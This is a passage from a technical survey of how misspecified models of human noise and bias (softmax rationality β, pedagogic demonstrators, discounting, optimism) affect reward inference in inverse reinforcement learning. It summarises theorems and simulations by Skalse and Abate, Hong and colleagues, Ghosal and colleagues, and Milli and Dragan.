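The median regret was zero in every row, so most of the errors changed the learner's beliefs without changing its plan. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases of very high regret, the worst nearly 25. These can happen when the person's choice is the worst option on the learner's list. Freedman and colleagues describe a person who must choose between two bad paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. The learner's list leaves out the rejected path and includes shorter paths with less lava, so the learner infers that the person prefers long paths with as much lava as possible.

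Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected regret from this kind of error is zero if the person would choose the same option from either list and each mismatch is as likely as its reverse. This explains why the first two rows of the table cancel. Real oversights are unlikely to be so balanced, since a shopper will probably miss things that are in the shop's database far more often than they see things the database lacks.

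They suggest giving the learner a list that is too long rather than too short, because this makes the disastrous case less likely. But with a list that is too long, the learner will still infer a preference from every option the person overlooked. The peanuts are one example. In another of their experiments, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the learner's list also included a path that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. That extra path led to a regret of 0.67.

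### Demonstrators who act to teach

So far the demonstrator has simply been pursuing a reward. But someone who knows a robot is watching may choose actions that make the reward clear, even if they would not otherwise choose them. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person *literal* if they simply pursue the reward and *pedagogic* if they try to teach it.

In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether they may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, whereas a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone use the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, the probability that grass is forbidden rises to two thirds, but if it assumes the person is pedagogic, it becomes certain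 that grass is forbidden, because a pedagogic person would have walked on the grass if it were allowed.

The two possible mistakes are not equally bad. If the robot treats a teacher as literal, it draws the right conclusion too weakly. If it treats a literal person as a teacher, then whenever grass is allowed and the person happens to use the pavement, the robot becomes certain of something false. Milli and Dragan prove a general version of this for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff U:

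$$U(\text{ped.}, \text{ped.}) \ge U(\text{ped.}, \text{lit.}) \ge U(\text{lit.}, \text{lit.}) \ge U(\text{lit.}, \text{ped.})$$

The person comes first in each pair and the robot's assumption second. The first and last inequalities hold because a robot does best when its assumption is correct. The middle one holds because, by definition, teaching a literal robot is at least as good as not trying to teach it.

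They tested this on existing data from 60 people, who moved through grids where each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. In the literal condition, people earned points only for their own moves. In the other condition, a learner would watch their demonstration, and they also earned the points the learner later scored. People in this second condition visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped over safe tiles several times. A softmax model of a literal person has to treat such loops as mistakes, so fitting β with the reward known would give a lower value for people who were trying to be clear.

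As the theorem predicts, the robot did worse when it assumed that literal people were teaching than when it assumed that teachers were acting literally. Surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference was not significant. One reason seems to be that people vary. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of the people in the teaching condition better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The mixture explains only part of the gap, so the real teachers must also have differed from the model in other ways.

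A mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' actions much better than either alone, but using it did not make the robot's inferences more accurate. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with an example that has two possible rewards and nine demonstrations. One model gives the demonstrations four times the probability that the other does, yet gives the true rewards a lower probability (0.125 against 0.148). The example depends on a prior that treats the two rewards as equally common, although one produced six of the nine demonstrations. If the prior matched the data, the model that predicted the demonstrations better would also infer the rewards more accurately.

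The same thing can happen with a correct prior if both models are wrong. Suppose one model predicts very accurately how fast a person walks but wrongly predicts which way they turn. If they walk at the same speed whether they want the café or the library, accurate speed predictions don't help infer the goal. The divergence includes every error in predicting behaviour, but the inferred reward depends only on how the predictions differ between rewards. The β with the lowest divergence may therefore not be the best one for inferring rewards.

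### Separate parameters for separate errors

Since β absorbs so many kinds of error, one could give each kind its own parameter. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this for language models playing three games in which private gain conflicts with the good of the group or the environment. Its model has a precision parameter, which corresponds to β, and others for lapses, for repeating the previous action, for discounting the future and for sometimes looking only one step ahead. All of these are estimated together with the player's preferences, so play that looks selfish may turn out to be the result of poor planning.

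The full model predicted new choices better than restricted versions and a model of optimal planning did. Models fitted to one game also had some success in predicting play in the others. Good prediction does not guarantee good inference, so it is more informative to compare the inferred preferences with those that Abels and colleagues had assigned to the players, using 24 different profiles. The two broadly matched. Where they did not, the estimate may have been wrong, or the language model may not have followed its instructions.

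The table summarises how each kind of error affects a learner that uses only the softmax. In the middle column, the learner knows the reward and fits β, as in a calibration task. In the last column, it fixes β and infers the reward.

| Kind of error | Effect on the fitted β | Effect on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses | Lowers it, most of all when the stakes are high | Makes large gaps look too small if β comes from low-stakes choices, and small gaps too large if it comes from high-stakes ones |
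| Unequal difficulty | Gives a compromise between easy and hard choices | Exaggerates what the person cares about in easy choices compared with hard ones |
| Systematic bias | Lowers it, to zero if the bias dominates | Reverses the preference wherever the biased action is the usual one |
| Unnoticed options | Lowers it if the person missed better options, and can raise it if they missed worse ones | Adds a liking for whatever sets the chosen option apart from the ones they missed |
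| Teaching | Lowers it when demonstrations include detours | Can make correct conclusions too weak, or make detours look attractive in themselves |

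## How wrong can the noise model be before the inferred reward is wrong?

No softmax describes a person's errors exactly, so a reward learner is only useful if it can tolerate some misspecification. The smoker and the shopper show what can go wrong, but not how much misspecification is too much. Two groups of researchers have proved general results on this question, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors". Hong, Bhatia and Dragan are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, and expect the inferred reward to improve as models of people improve.

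### When the learner still finds the best actions

In their first paper on the subject, from 2023, Skalse and Abate consider a learner with unlimited data. The demonstrator has a true reward R* and turns it into behaviour by some rule g. The learner assumes a different rule, f, and returns a reward R_h that would produce the same behaviour under its own rule:

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

The misspecification is harmless if R_h is always equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires both rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

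A softmax learner meets the weaker standard exactly when the demonstrator's most probable actions are the optimal ones, in every state and for every possible reward. The margin does not matter, so with two actions, choosing the better one 51% of the time is enough. The demonstrator must also take every action with nonzero probability, although Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to work without this condition.

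The theorem holds because a softmax learner with unrestricted rewards can fit any such behaviour. It first finds action values whose softmax matches the observed probabilities, then gets a reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each action value. The action with the highest inferred value is the one the demonstrator takes most often, so the learner identifies the best action whenever the demonstrator takes it more often than any other.

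People who lapse at random and people who find some choices harder than others both pass this test. The smoker fails it, and a demonstrator who follows soft values can fail it too. Suppose the left passage in the maze with the gate takes 3.8 moves on average instead of 4, so that going left is best. This demonstrator still goes right 62% of the time because soft values include a bonus for having a choice later, so a learner that uses optimal action values infers that right is better.

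The guarantee also requires that the learner can give every action in every state its own reward. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to a person and a pear is worth 2, and in every choice they take the better option most often. They take an apple over nothing 95% of the time (β = 3) and a pear over nothing 88% of the time (β = 1). Choosing between the two fruits is harder for them, and they take the pear 52.5% of the time (β = 0.1).

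A learner that can give the pear a different reward in each situation fits all three frequencies and recommends the right option every time. If the learner must give each fruit a single value, no pair of values fits all three frequencies exactly. With an assumed β of 1 and equal numbers of each choice, the closest fit is 2.42 for the apple and 2.38 for the pear, so the learner recommends the apple. Skalse and Abate show that their theorems also hold for restricted sets of rewards, but only if some reward in the set explains the behaviour exactly. Most practical learners use a restricted set, such as weighted sums of features, which may not contain such a reward.

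### Why only β can be wrong

The stronger standard, recovering the full ranking of policies, leaves much less room for error. A softmax learner meets it only if the demonstrator also follows a softmax over optimal action values, with the same β in every state. The learner can assume the wrong value of β, and the true β can depend on the reward, so that a person is more careful in pursuing some goals than others. In the lunch and insurance example, where β varies between states, the learner chose the right lunch and the right insurance policy but ranked the two packages in the wrong order.

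If a demonstrator with reward R behaves exactly as the learner would expect of someone with a modified reward, t(R), the learner will infer t(R) or a reward it cannot distinguish from t(R). This is harmless if t never changes the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that every harmless rule for the demonstrator's behaviour has this form. We can therefore find them all by listing the modifications that preserve the ranking and working out how a softmax agent would behave with each modified reward.

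Of the three modifications that preserve the ranking, potential shaping and moving reward between outcomes leave a softmax agent's behaviour unchanged, so only multiplying by a positive constant matters here. Let A be the *advantage*, an action's value minus the value of the best action in that state. If the modification multiplies the reward by c, then

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta A_{t(R)}(s,a)} = e^{(\beta c) A_R(s,a)}$$

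The result is a softmax with βc in place of β, and the proof shows that no other form is possible. Many more modifications are harmless under the weaker standard that the learner only needs the right optimal policies, because any change that keeps the same best actions in every state is allowed.

Other behavioural models are less robust to misspecification. A learner that assumes soft values recovers the ranking only if the demonstrator follows the same rule, though the assumed weight on entropy can be wrong. A learner that assumes perfect behaviour is not robust to any misspecification, even by the weaker standard.

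### A wrong discount factor or a wrong map

These guarantees assume that the learner has the right discount factor and transition rule. Skalse and Abate prove that if either is wrong, a softmax learner may infer a reward that doesn't even have the right optimal policies.

Suppose a person can take a reward of 1 now or accept a loan that brings 90 now and costs 99 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loan is worth 90 − 0.9 × 99 = 0.9, so they usually take the 1. A learner that knows the repayment but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 infers from their choices that the loan brings 90.99, because 90.99 − 0.91 × 99 = 0.9. If the learner also plans with 0.91, the two errors cancel and it takes the 1. If someone then corrects the discount factor to 0.9 but keeps the inferred reward, the loan seems to be worth 90.99 − 0.9 × 99 = 1.89, and the learner takes it.

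The errors always cancel when a softmax learner plans in the same environment with the same wrong assumptions, because its best actions are the ones the demonstrator took most often. That may be enough for imitation, but not for using the reward elsewhere.

The transition rule causes a similar problem. In an example based on one by Skalse and Abate, a person moves across an icy grid. When they try to step right, they are equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward gives 1 for each of these movements. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, so both average 1. If movements to the left have the same numbers with the opposite sign, the two rewards produce identical behaviour on the ice. Once the ice melts and every step succeeds, the first reward favours walking right and the second favours walking left.

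This ambiguity would remain even if the noise model were perfect. For the same reason, none of the guarantees carries over to an environment with different transitions or a different discount factor, although they all carry over to a different starting position.

### How far is one reward from another?

In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a discount factor close to the right one would lead to a reward with similar optimal policies. To test this, they needed to measure how far apart two rewards are. The straight-line distance between two tables of reward values works poorly, because doubling every reward can move a table a long way without changing how it ranks policies, and two tables of tiny numbers can be very close yet rank policies in opposite orders.

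Their 2024 paper compares two rewards using a distance called STARC. The first step is to replace each reward with the shortest one that differs from it only by potential shaping or by moving reward between outcomes, where a reward's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each replacement is then divided by its length, so that scale no longer matters. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the two results. It is 0 if the original rewards rank policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in exactly opposite orders.

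For a single choice, the first step in calculating the STARC distance only subtracts the average. Suppose the café is worth 2 to someone, the library 1 and the park 0, and a learner swaps the values of the café and the library. After subtracting the averages, the two rewards are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), and the STARC distance between them is 0.5. By Skalse and Abate's formula, nearly unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, although they describe 0.5 as the distance between such rewards. The distance sets upper and lower limits on the worst possible loss from optimising one reward instead of the other.

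By this measure, a wrong β causes no error. But if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 in any environment where actions affect the next state. The same is true if the transition rule is wrong by any amount. For example, the learner's error of 0.01 in the discount factor shifted the loan's value by 0.99 because the repayment was so large. A smaller error would need a larger loan to have the same effect, but the theorem allows rewards of any size.

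Small changes in behaviour can be just as harmful. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner is robust to them exactly when rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No continuous behavioural model has this property, where continuous means that a small enough change in the reward never makes behaviour jump. This rules out the softmax. Suppose tea is worth 0.02 more than coffee to one person and 0.02 less to another. Their preferences are opposite, so the distance between their rewards is 1, the maximum. But at β = 1, the first chooses tea 50.5% of the time and the second 49.5%, so a shift of one percentage point would make one person look like the other.

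Requiring rewards to have a certain length does not exclude such weak preferences, because potential shaping can make a reward arbitrarily long without affecting behaviour. Restricting the length after removing the shaping would help more. If the learner could assume that this length lay between two positive limits, small enough changes in a softmax policy could cause only small errors in the reward. The upper limit matters because a person with very strong preferences almost always takes the best option, which reveals little about how the others compare.

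"Very mild misspecification" therefore means an arbitrarily small error in the action probabilities, the discount factor or the transition rule. The theorems show that the resulting error is large for some rewards, but not that it is large for most. Skalse and Abate explain how to weaken the requirement that a guarantee cover every reward. If a set of plausible rewards contains the true one with 95% probability, and the learner always picks from that set when it can, a guarantee that covers only that set holds with at least 95% probability.

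### People who change their minds as time passes

People may not discount future rewards by a constant factor. Constant-factor discounting, known as *exponential* discounting, keeps preferences consistent over time. Research in psychology and economics suggests that *hyperbolic* discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. Someone who discounts hyperbolically can plan to do something and then decide against it when the moment comes.

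*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards has 30, and going home has 0. With k = 1, a person who has not yet joined values the full plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worth doing. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

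Their choice depends on how they deal with the conflict. A *resolute* agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naïve* agent buys the membership, expecting to use it, but goes home instead. A *sophisticated* agent foresees this and never joins. With exponential discounting, all three would act alike. Skalse and Abate define a softmax version of each agent.

At β = 1, the naïve agent buys a membership 73% of the time and, after buying one, goes home 73% of the time. A learner that assumes exponential discounting, uses the right β and gives going home a reward of 0 will infer that buying a membership has a reward of +1, when the true reward is −1. This happens whatever discount factor the learner uses.

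A learner with the right discount function is not forced to this conclusion, but it still cannot rule it out, because a naïve agent would behave exactly the same if the rewards were 1 for buying, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefits. The difference matters for a program meant to help the person plan consistently. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best plan under the true rewards is to join and exercise, which is worth 8.9, while the best plan under the alternative rewards is to join and go home.

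Skalse and Abate prove that, for tasks that always end after a limited number of steps, naïve and sophisticated behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. In nearly all such tasks, the remaining ambiguity is too great to work out the best policy for an agent that discounts the next step differently. These results assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator discounts. Skalse and Abate leave the effect of a wrong discount function to later work.

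### A bound on the average error

Hong and colleagues study a learner that estimates reward parameters θ, such as the value of reaching a goal, by maximum likelihood. They measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

When actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, even a small error in the noise model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any finite record of behaviour and any limit on the model's error, there is a demonstrator for whom the model stays within the limit in every state and under every reward, but the learner's squared error is still more than half the largest possible. The recorded actions are also the ones this demonstrator is most likely to take.

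The constructed demonstrator matches the learner's model except under one reward, chosen to be far from the one the learner would infer. Under that reward, the demonstrator has added narrow spikes of probability at exactly the recorded actions. Because actions are continuous, the spikes can be narrow enough to leave the divergence almost unchanged, yet they make the recorded actions most probable under the distant reward.

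Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the demonstrator's bias would have to coincide with the actions in the data. The demonstrator would also rarely act inside the spikes, so a second record would probably not contain the same actions.

Their positive result rules out such spikes by assuming that policies are *strongly log-concave*. This means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve always bends downwards at a rate of at least c. The condition applies to both the person's behaviour and the learner's model. If exactly one set of parameters also fits the person's true policy best, then

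$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde{\pi})\right]$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the reward parameters. The right side contains the divergence between the person's real policy π* and the model's policy π̃ under the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving this divergence halves the upper limit on the squared error.

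Hong and colleagues illustrate the assumption with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them prefer vanilla. The assumption can fail even in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares where going up is best if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not if it is in between.

The size of c also matters, because the bound weakens as c shrinks. For a softmax choice between two options with β = 1, the rate of bending is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. This rate is 0.25 when the options are equally good, which makes the factor 2/c equal to 8. If the gap in value can be as large as 4, c falls to 0.018 and the factor rises to 113, so the bound is weakest for people who rarely make mistakes.

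Suppose tea is worth 0.2 more than coffee to someone, so a softmax with β = 1 predicts that they choose tea 55% of the time. Because they have a habit of ordering coffee, they actually choose tea 47.5% of the time. The divergence is only 0.011, but the learner infers that coffee is worth 0.1 more than tea. The squared error is 0.09, about eight times the divergence, which is close to the most the theorem allows.

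Hong and colleagues would count this as a small error, because the inferred difference is off by only 0.3. The error is as large as possible by Skalse and Abate's distance, because the ranking is reversed. A program that always served this person coffee would get every order wrong, but each mistake would lower their reward by only 0.2.

Hong and colleagues also consider people who are wrong about the transition rule or who care too little about the future. The divergence is at most proportional to the error in the transition rule or the discount factor, which seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's results. However, these bounds include the largest possible reward, R_max. For two discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ and a set of |𝒜| actions, the limit is

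$$\frac{2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma_1)(1-\gamma_2)}\,|\gamma_1-\gamma_2|$$

In the loan example, if no reward could exceed 3, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor could shift the loan's value by at most 0.03. But the limit on the divergence can be very loose. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it is 500 per decision. A divergence of 0.011 was enough to reverse the tea drinker's preference.

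### Tests with one unknown number

The bounds are loose and log-concavity is hard to check, so the experiments are important evidence about ordinary biases. Hong and colleagues first used three grids of 32 squares. A simulated agent could head for a distant goal worth 3 or a nearby stopping point worth 1, and had to avoid lava on the way. It moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner was given the whole reward function except the goal's value, which it had to choose from 64 candidates between 1 and 4.

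In one set of tests, the agent underestimated how often it would slip, so it took risks to reach the goal. In another, it cared too little about the future, so it preferred the stopping point. The learner's model included neither bias. In all three grids, small divergences came with small errors in the goal's value, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The divergence predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief about slipping did. The same false belief changed behaviour more in one grid than in the others, and the reward error was also larger there.

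The second task was Lunar Lander, with 32 candidate positions for the landing pad. The simulated pilots either misjudged the effect of their engines or had not finished learning the game. The researchers ran each test on ten data sets of 10,000 observations each. Again, the reward error did not jump suddenly as the bias grew.

To test human errors, the researchers pooled recordings of ten people playing a version with a few discrete controls and trained a policy to imitate them. This cloned policy served as the demonstrator. The learner modeled the demonstrator as a mixture of near-optimal play and the cloned policy. As the researchers gradually increased the cloned policy's share of the mixture, the learner inferred the pad's position more accurately.

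Some improvement was inevitable because the model ended up identical to the demonstrator's policy. The useful finding is that nearly correct models along the way did not produce terrible reward estimates. But each step moved the model straight towards the demonstrator's policy, and adding one realistic bias to a softmax may not do that. The cloned policy also averages over ten people, so it may not describe any of them.

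In each of these tests, the learner infers a single number within a known range. A learner that only has to infer where a landing pad is between the left and right edges of the screen cannot confuse the true reward with a shaped version of it, or infer a reward for crashing. The tests show that common biases can be fairly harmless in this setting, but they provide little evidence about a learner with thousands of free parameters.

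### Which theorems apply?

The two groups' main assumptions differ in several ways.

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | Usually any reward for any transition | Parameters with a single best fit |
| Data | Unlimited | A finite record, or an average over many records |
| Error in the model | Any departure from the assumed rule | Divergence, averaged over visited states in the positive result |
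| Error in the reward | A change in the ranking of policies or the set of optimal ones | Squared distance between parameters |
| Guarantee | Must hold for every reward considered | Holds on average, for the true reward |

The first row probably matters most. If a learner can choose any reward table, potential shaping changes the table without changing the probability of any action. The log-probabilities are then flat in some directions, so c is zero and Hong and colleagues' bound does not apply. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption of a unique best fit fails in most real cases, and that nobody has shown when to expect strong log-concavity. Hong and colleagues accept that their bound could mislead someone who relies on it when its conditions fail.

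Their conditions are at least plausible for a robot that estimates two or three reward weights in a familiar kitchen, and a better model of the person should usually help there. A neural network that learns a reward from scratch is closer to Skalse and Abate's setting. It may find the right actions in situations the demonstrations cover, but its reward could be badly wrong in ways the data do not show.

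Neither group guarantees how well a program will perform in a new environment. Hong and colleagues measure errors in the parameters because, for any small difference between two rewards, there may be an environment that magnifies it.

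## Does fitting the parameter to a person's data improve the inferred reward?

Skalse and Abate proved that a softmax learner ranks policies correctly whatever β it assumes, but only if it has unlimited data and can scale rewards to fit the behaviour. Ghosal and colleagues studied a learner that had five responses to learn from and considered only rewards of the same magnitude, so it could not offset a wrong β by rescaling the reward. They tested whether measuring β on calibration tasks, where the reward is known, gives better results than assuming a default.

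### Measuring β first

The simulated person moves around a 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours and a goal in one corner. A reward gives each colour a value, and the four values form a vector of length 1. The learner chooses among 1,000 such vectors.

The learner first assigns the person four random calibration rewards, collects five responses to each, and fits β to those 20 responses. The person then pursues a new reward, which the learner infers from five more responses using the fitted β. Ghosal and colleagues compared this learner with one that always assumes β = 1 and with an oracle that has an exact model of the person, including any bias.

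The responses were demonstrations, comparisons of two paths, or stop signals. For a stop signal, the person sees the robot's planned path and chooses where to end it. The model is a softmax over the total reward collected by each possible stopping point.

To score a learner, they took the best policy for its average inferred reward and measured how much true reward that policy earned:

$$\text{regret} = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{inferred}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{true}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

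A regret of 0 means the policy did as well as one based on the true reward, and a regret of 1 means it did no better than moving at random.

### What fitting gained

When the simulated person chose by softmax, the fitted β was off by only about 0.05 on average, and the learner did about as well as the oracle. Using the default β of 1 did much worse when the person was very noisy. So 20 responses can be enough to measure β if the reward is known and the noise model is right.

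Ghosal and colleagues then gave the simulated person one of three biases.

| Bias | What the person does | Did fitting β reduce regret? |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Discounts future rewards too heavily | Yes |
| Extremal | Judges a path by its most intense moments | Yes |
| Optimism or pessimism | Misjudges how likely good outcomes are | No |

At its strongest, the extremal bias makes a path with one tile worth 0.9 and four worth nothing look better than five tiles worth 0.6 each. Optimism changes the probabilities the person uses for planning:

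$$\tilde{P}(s' \mid s,a) \propto P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{\tau\,(r(s,a) + \gamma V(s'))}$$

A positive τ makes the person optimistic and a negative τ makes them pessimistic. At τ = 40, one of the extreme settings, if one outcome is worth 0.1 more than another, the person overestimates the ratio of its probability to the other's by a factor of about 55.

A learner with a fitted β often did much worse than the oracle. Fitting worked better when the person was both moderately myopic and moderately extremal. In that case, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the oracle, although the standard errors were around 0.1.

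In all these tests, the person chose by softmax with β = 1, but applied it to distorted values. The default therefore had the right amount of noise and was wrong only about the bias. Fitting helped by letting β absorb some of that bias. With myopic demonstrators, assuming β = 0.5 brought the default learner closer to the fitted one, while assuming β = 5 left it further behind. Some of the benefit of fitting therefore came from using a lower β, which can be done without fitting it to the person's data.

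The benefit of fitting also depended on the type of feedback. When the person was myopic, fitting helped with comparisons over a narrow range of discount factors and hardly helped with stop signals. A person who misjudges what will happen can still compare two finished paths correctly, so a learner that had identified this bias could avoid its effects by asking for comparisons.

### Why a good fit was not enough

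Ghosal and colleagues investigated why fitting sometimes failed by working out what would happen with unlimited data. They first checked whether the best β stayed the same across rewards, since otherwise a value measured on calibration tasks would be wrong for the real task. The best β hardly changed for myopic people but varied more for optimistic ones.

They also measured the divergence between the biased person's behaviour and the softmax behaviour for each candidate reward. For very optimistic or pessimistic people, no candidate reward produced softmax behaviour close to theirs. For extremely myopic people, with a discount factor of 0.1, the divergence was near zero and β was stable, but the fitted learner still did worse than the oracle.

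In both failures, all the candidate rewards fitted about equally (well in the myopic case, badly in the optimistic one), so the behaviour provided little evidence for the true reward over the others. With the extremal bias, too, the fitted learner matched the oracle only when some rewards fitted clearly better than others.

A β near zero can cause this. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.1 chooses between a route to a reward of 1 three moves away and a route with no reward. The discounted reward is only 0.001, so at β = 1 they take the better route about 50.02% of the time. A learner that ignores discounting can match this exactly with β = 0.001. But at that β, every reward vector of length 1 predicts nearly a coin toss, so they all fit.

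### Is a low guess safer than a high one?

Regret rose a lot when the simulated person was noisier than the default assumed, but hardly at all when the person was more reliable. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise setting the parameter too low rather than too high when its value is uncertain, and they support this with three propositions.

Proposition 1 states that if the person always chooses the best option, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes. Guessing β too low would then do no harm when the demonstrator is perfect. But the proof leaves out the denominator of the softmax, and when it is included, a reward with larger gaps between options can fit the choices better than the true reward.

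Suppose a red tile is worth 0.8, a blue one 0.6 and a green one 0, so the reward vector has length 1. A perfect demonstrator choosing between red and blue picks red. At an assumed β of 1, the true reward gives that choice a probability of only 0.55, because red is worth just 0.2 more than blue. An incorrect reward of 0.71 for red, −0.71 for blue and 0 for green gives it a probability of 0.80.

More data may not correct this. If the person compares red with blue twice as often as blue with green, and always chooses correctly, the best-fitting reward is 0.79 for red, −0.20 for blue and −0.59 for green. This ranks the colors correctly but gets the differences between their rewards wrong. The person prefers two blue tiles (total reward 1.2) to a red and a green (0.8), but the learner would choose the red and the green because it infers a total of 0.20 for them and −0.40 for the two blues.

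A weaker version of the proposition holds. If there are enough comparisons and they cover every possible trade-off between colours evenly, then by symmetry the true reward fits best at any β above zero. This may be why low guesses of β did little harm in the simulations, where the questions were random.

According to Proposition 2, the learner becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. The proof covers only the two extremes, β = 0 and β approaching infinity, and confidence need not rise steadily in between. Suppose the true reward above and its better-fitting rival start out equally likely. After the choice of red, the true reward has probability 0.41 and the rival 0.59 at β = 1, but the two are practically equal again at β = 50, because both rewards then make the choice almost certain. A very high β does, however, rule out any reward under which some observed choice was a mistake.

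That is the danger Proposition 3 describes, and its proof is sound. If the person makes a choice c that is worse than the best option c* by an amount d, then

$$P(c \mid r^*, \hat\beta) \le e^{-\hat\beta d}$$

where r* is the true reward and β̂ is the assumed β. For a mistake that costs 1, the limit is 0.37 at β̂ = 1 and 0.000045 at β̂ = 10.

Guessing β too low carries a much smaller penalty than guessing it too high. Suppose a person with β = 1 repeatedly chooses between two options that differ in value by 1, and so picks the worse one 27% of the time. Under the true reward, the average log-probability of their choices is −0.58 if the learner assumes β = 1, −0.69 if it assumes β = 0 (pure guessing), and −2.69 if it assumes β = 10. A learner that assumes β = 10 could make up the difference by shrinking the reward tenfold. But if it considers only rewards of length 1, it has to find a different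 reward, under which the mistakes were less serious or not mistakes at all.

Other simulations gave similar results. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a low guess for β helped most clearly when the learner had few demonstrations. In *Human irrationality*, treating biased people as softmax choosers with a high β of 10 worsened the inferences by far more than they varied between correctly modelled biases. That comparison does not separate the effect of the high β from the effect of ignoring the bias, but Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that fitting β would have recovered some of the loss.

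"Safer" here mainly means lower regret. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, underestimating β increased the squared error in the reward values. They suggest that the inferred rewards may have differed from the true ones by a constant that left behaviour unchanged. Averaging probably also added to the error, because a low β leaves many rewards plausible, and the average of vectors of length 1 that point in different directions is shorter than 1. The averaged reward may still lead to the right path, but it understates how much the person cares, which matters if the robot has to weigh the reward against a penalty of its own.

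### A wrong β leads to the wrong questions

A low guess for β can also do harm when the learner chooses what to ask. Ghosal and colleagues' active learner picks the question with the highest expected *information gain*, the one whose answer it expects to change its beliefs about the reward most. This gain depends on β. Suppose the learner considers two rewards equally likely, one that makes a red path worth 2 more than a blue path and one that makes it worth 2 less. One bit of information would identify the correct reward. Asking the person to compare the two paths provides nearly one bit if their β is 10, 0.47 bits if it is 1, and 0.007 bits if it is 0.1.

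In one test, the simulated person had a β of 10 for comparisons, 1 for stop signals and 0.1 for demonstrations. The default learner assumed 1 for all three, so it undervalued comparisons and overvalued demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues tried correcting β only for choosing questions, only for interpreting the answers, for both and for neither. Having the right β when choosing questions was particularly important in this test.

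In another test, the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stop signals, and the default was 10. The learner still mostly requested demonstrations, the most reliable feedback. Most of the harm instead came from treating demonstrations as ten times as reliable as they were.

Even when β is the same for every kind of feedback, its value affects which kind is most informative. At high β, demonstrations revealed more than comparisons, as expected, since a demonstration lets the person choose from all possible paths. At low β, comparisons were more informative, because a noisy demonstrator may take one of the many paths that reveal little about the reward, whereas a comparison can limit the choice to two paths that differ in a useful way. This counts against the common practice of always starting with demonstrations and then refining the result with comparisons.

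*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) found less sensitivity to errors in β. Its method selects both the conversation to ask about and the person to ask. In a simulation, adding a random amount of up to 3 to each β during selection did not noticeably affect performance. However, these errors only increased β, and unlike in Ghosal and colleagues' tests, the learner did not have to choose between different kinds of feedback.

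*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) points out that a noisier teacher can be more useful to ask than a more reliable one, because the noisier teacher's mistakes reveal how far apart two options are. At β = 50, a teacher picks the better option almost every time whether it is worth 1 more or 3 more, while at β = 1 the rates are 73% and 95%. But too much noise makes the gap hard to estimate. The noisy teacher in the paper's own example has a β of 0.01, and telling a gap of 6 from a gap of 8 by two standard errors would take about 40,000 of that teacher's answers.

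### A study with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also tested fitting on seven people, using the same kind of grid. The screen showed the value of each colour, and participants gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Demonstrating was deliberately hard, because the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in the same direction if the participant pressed no key. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

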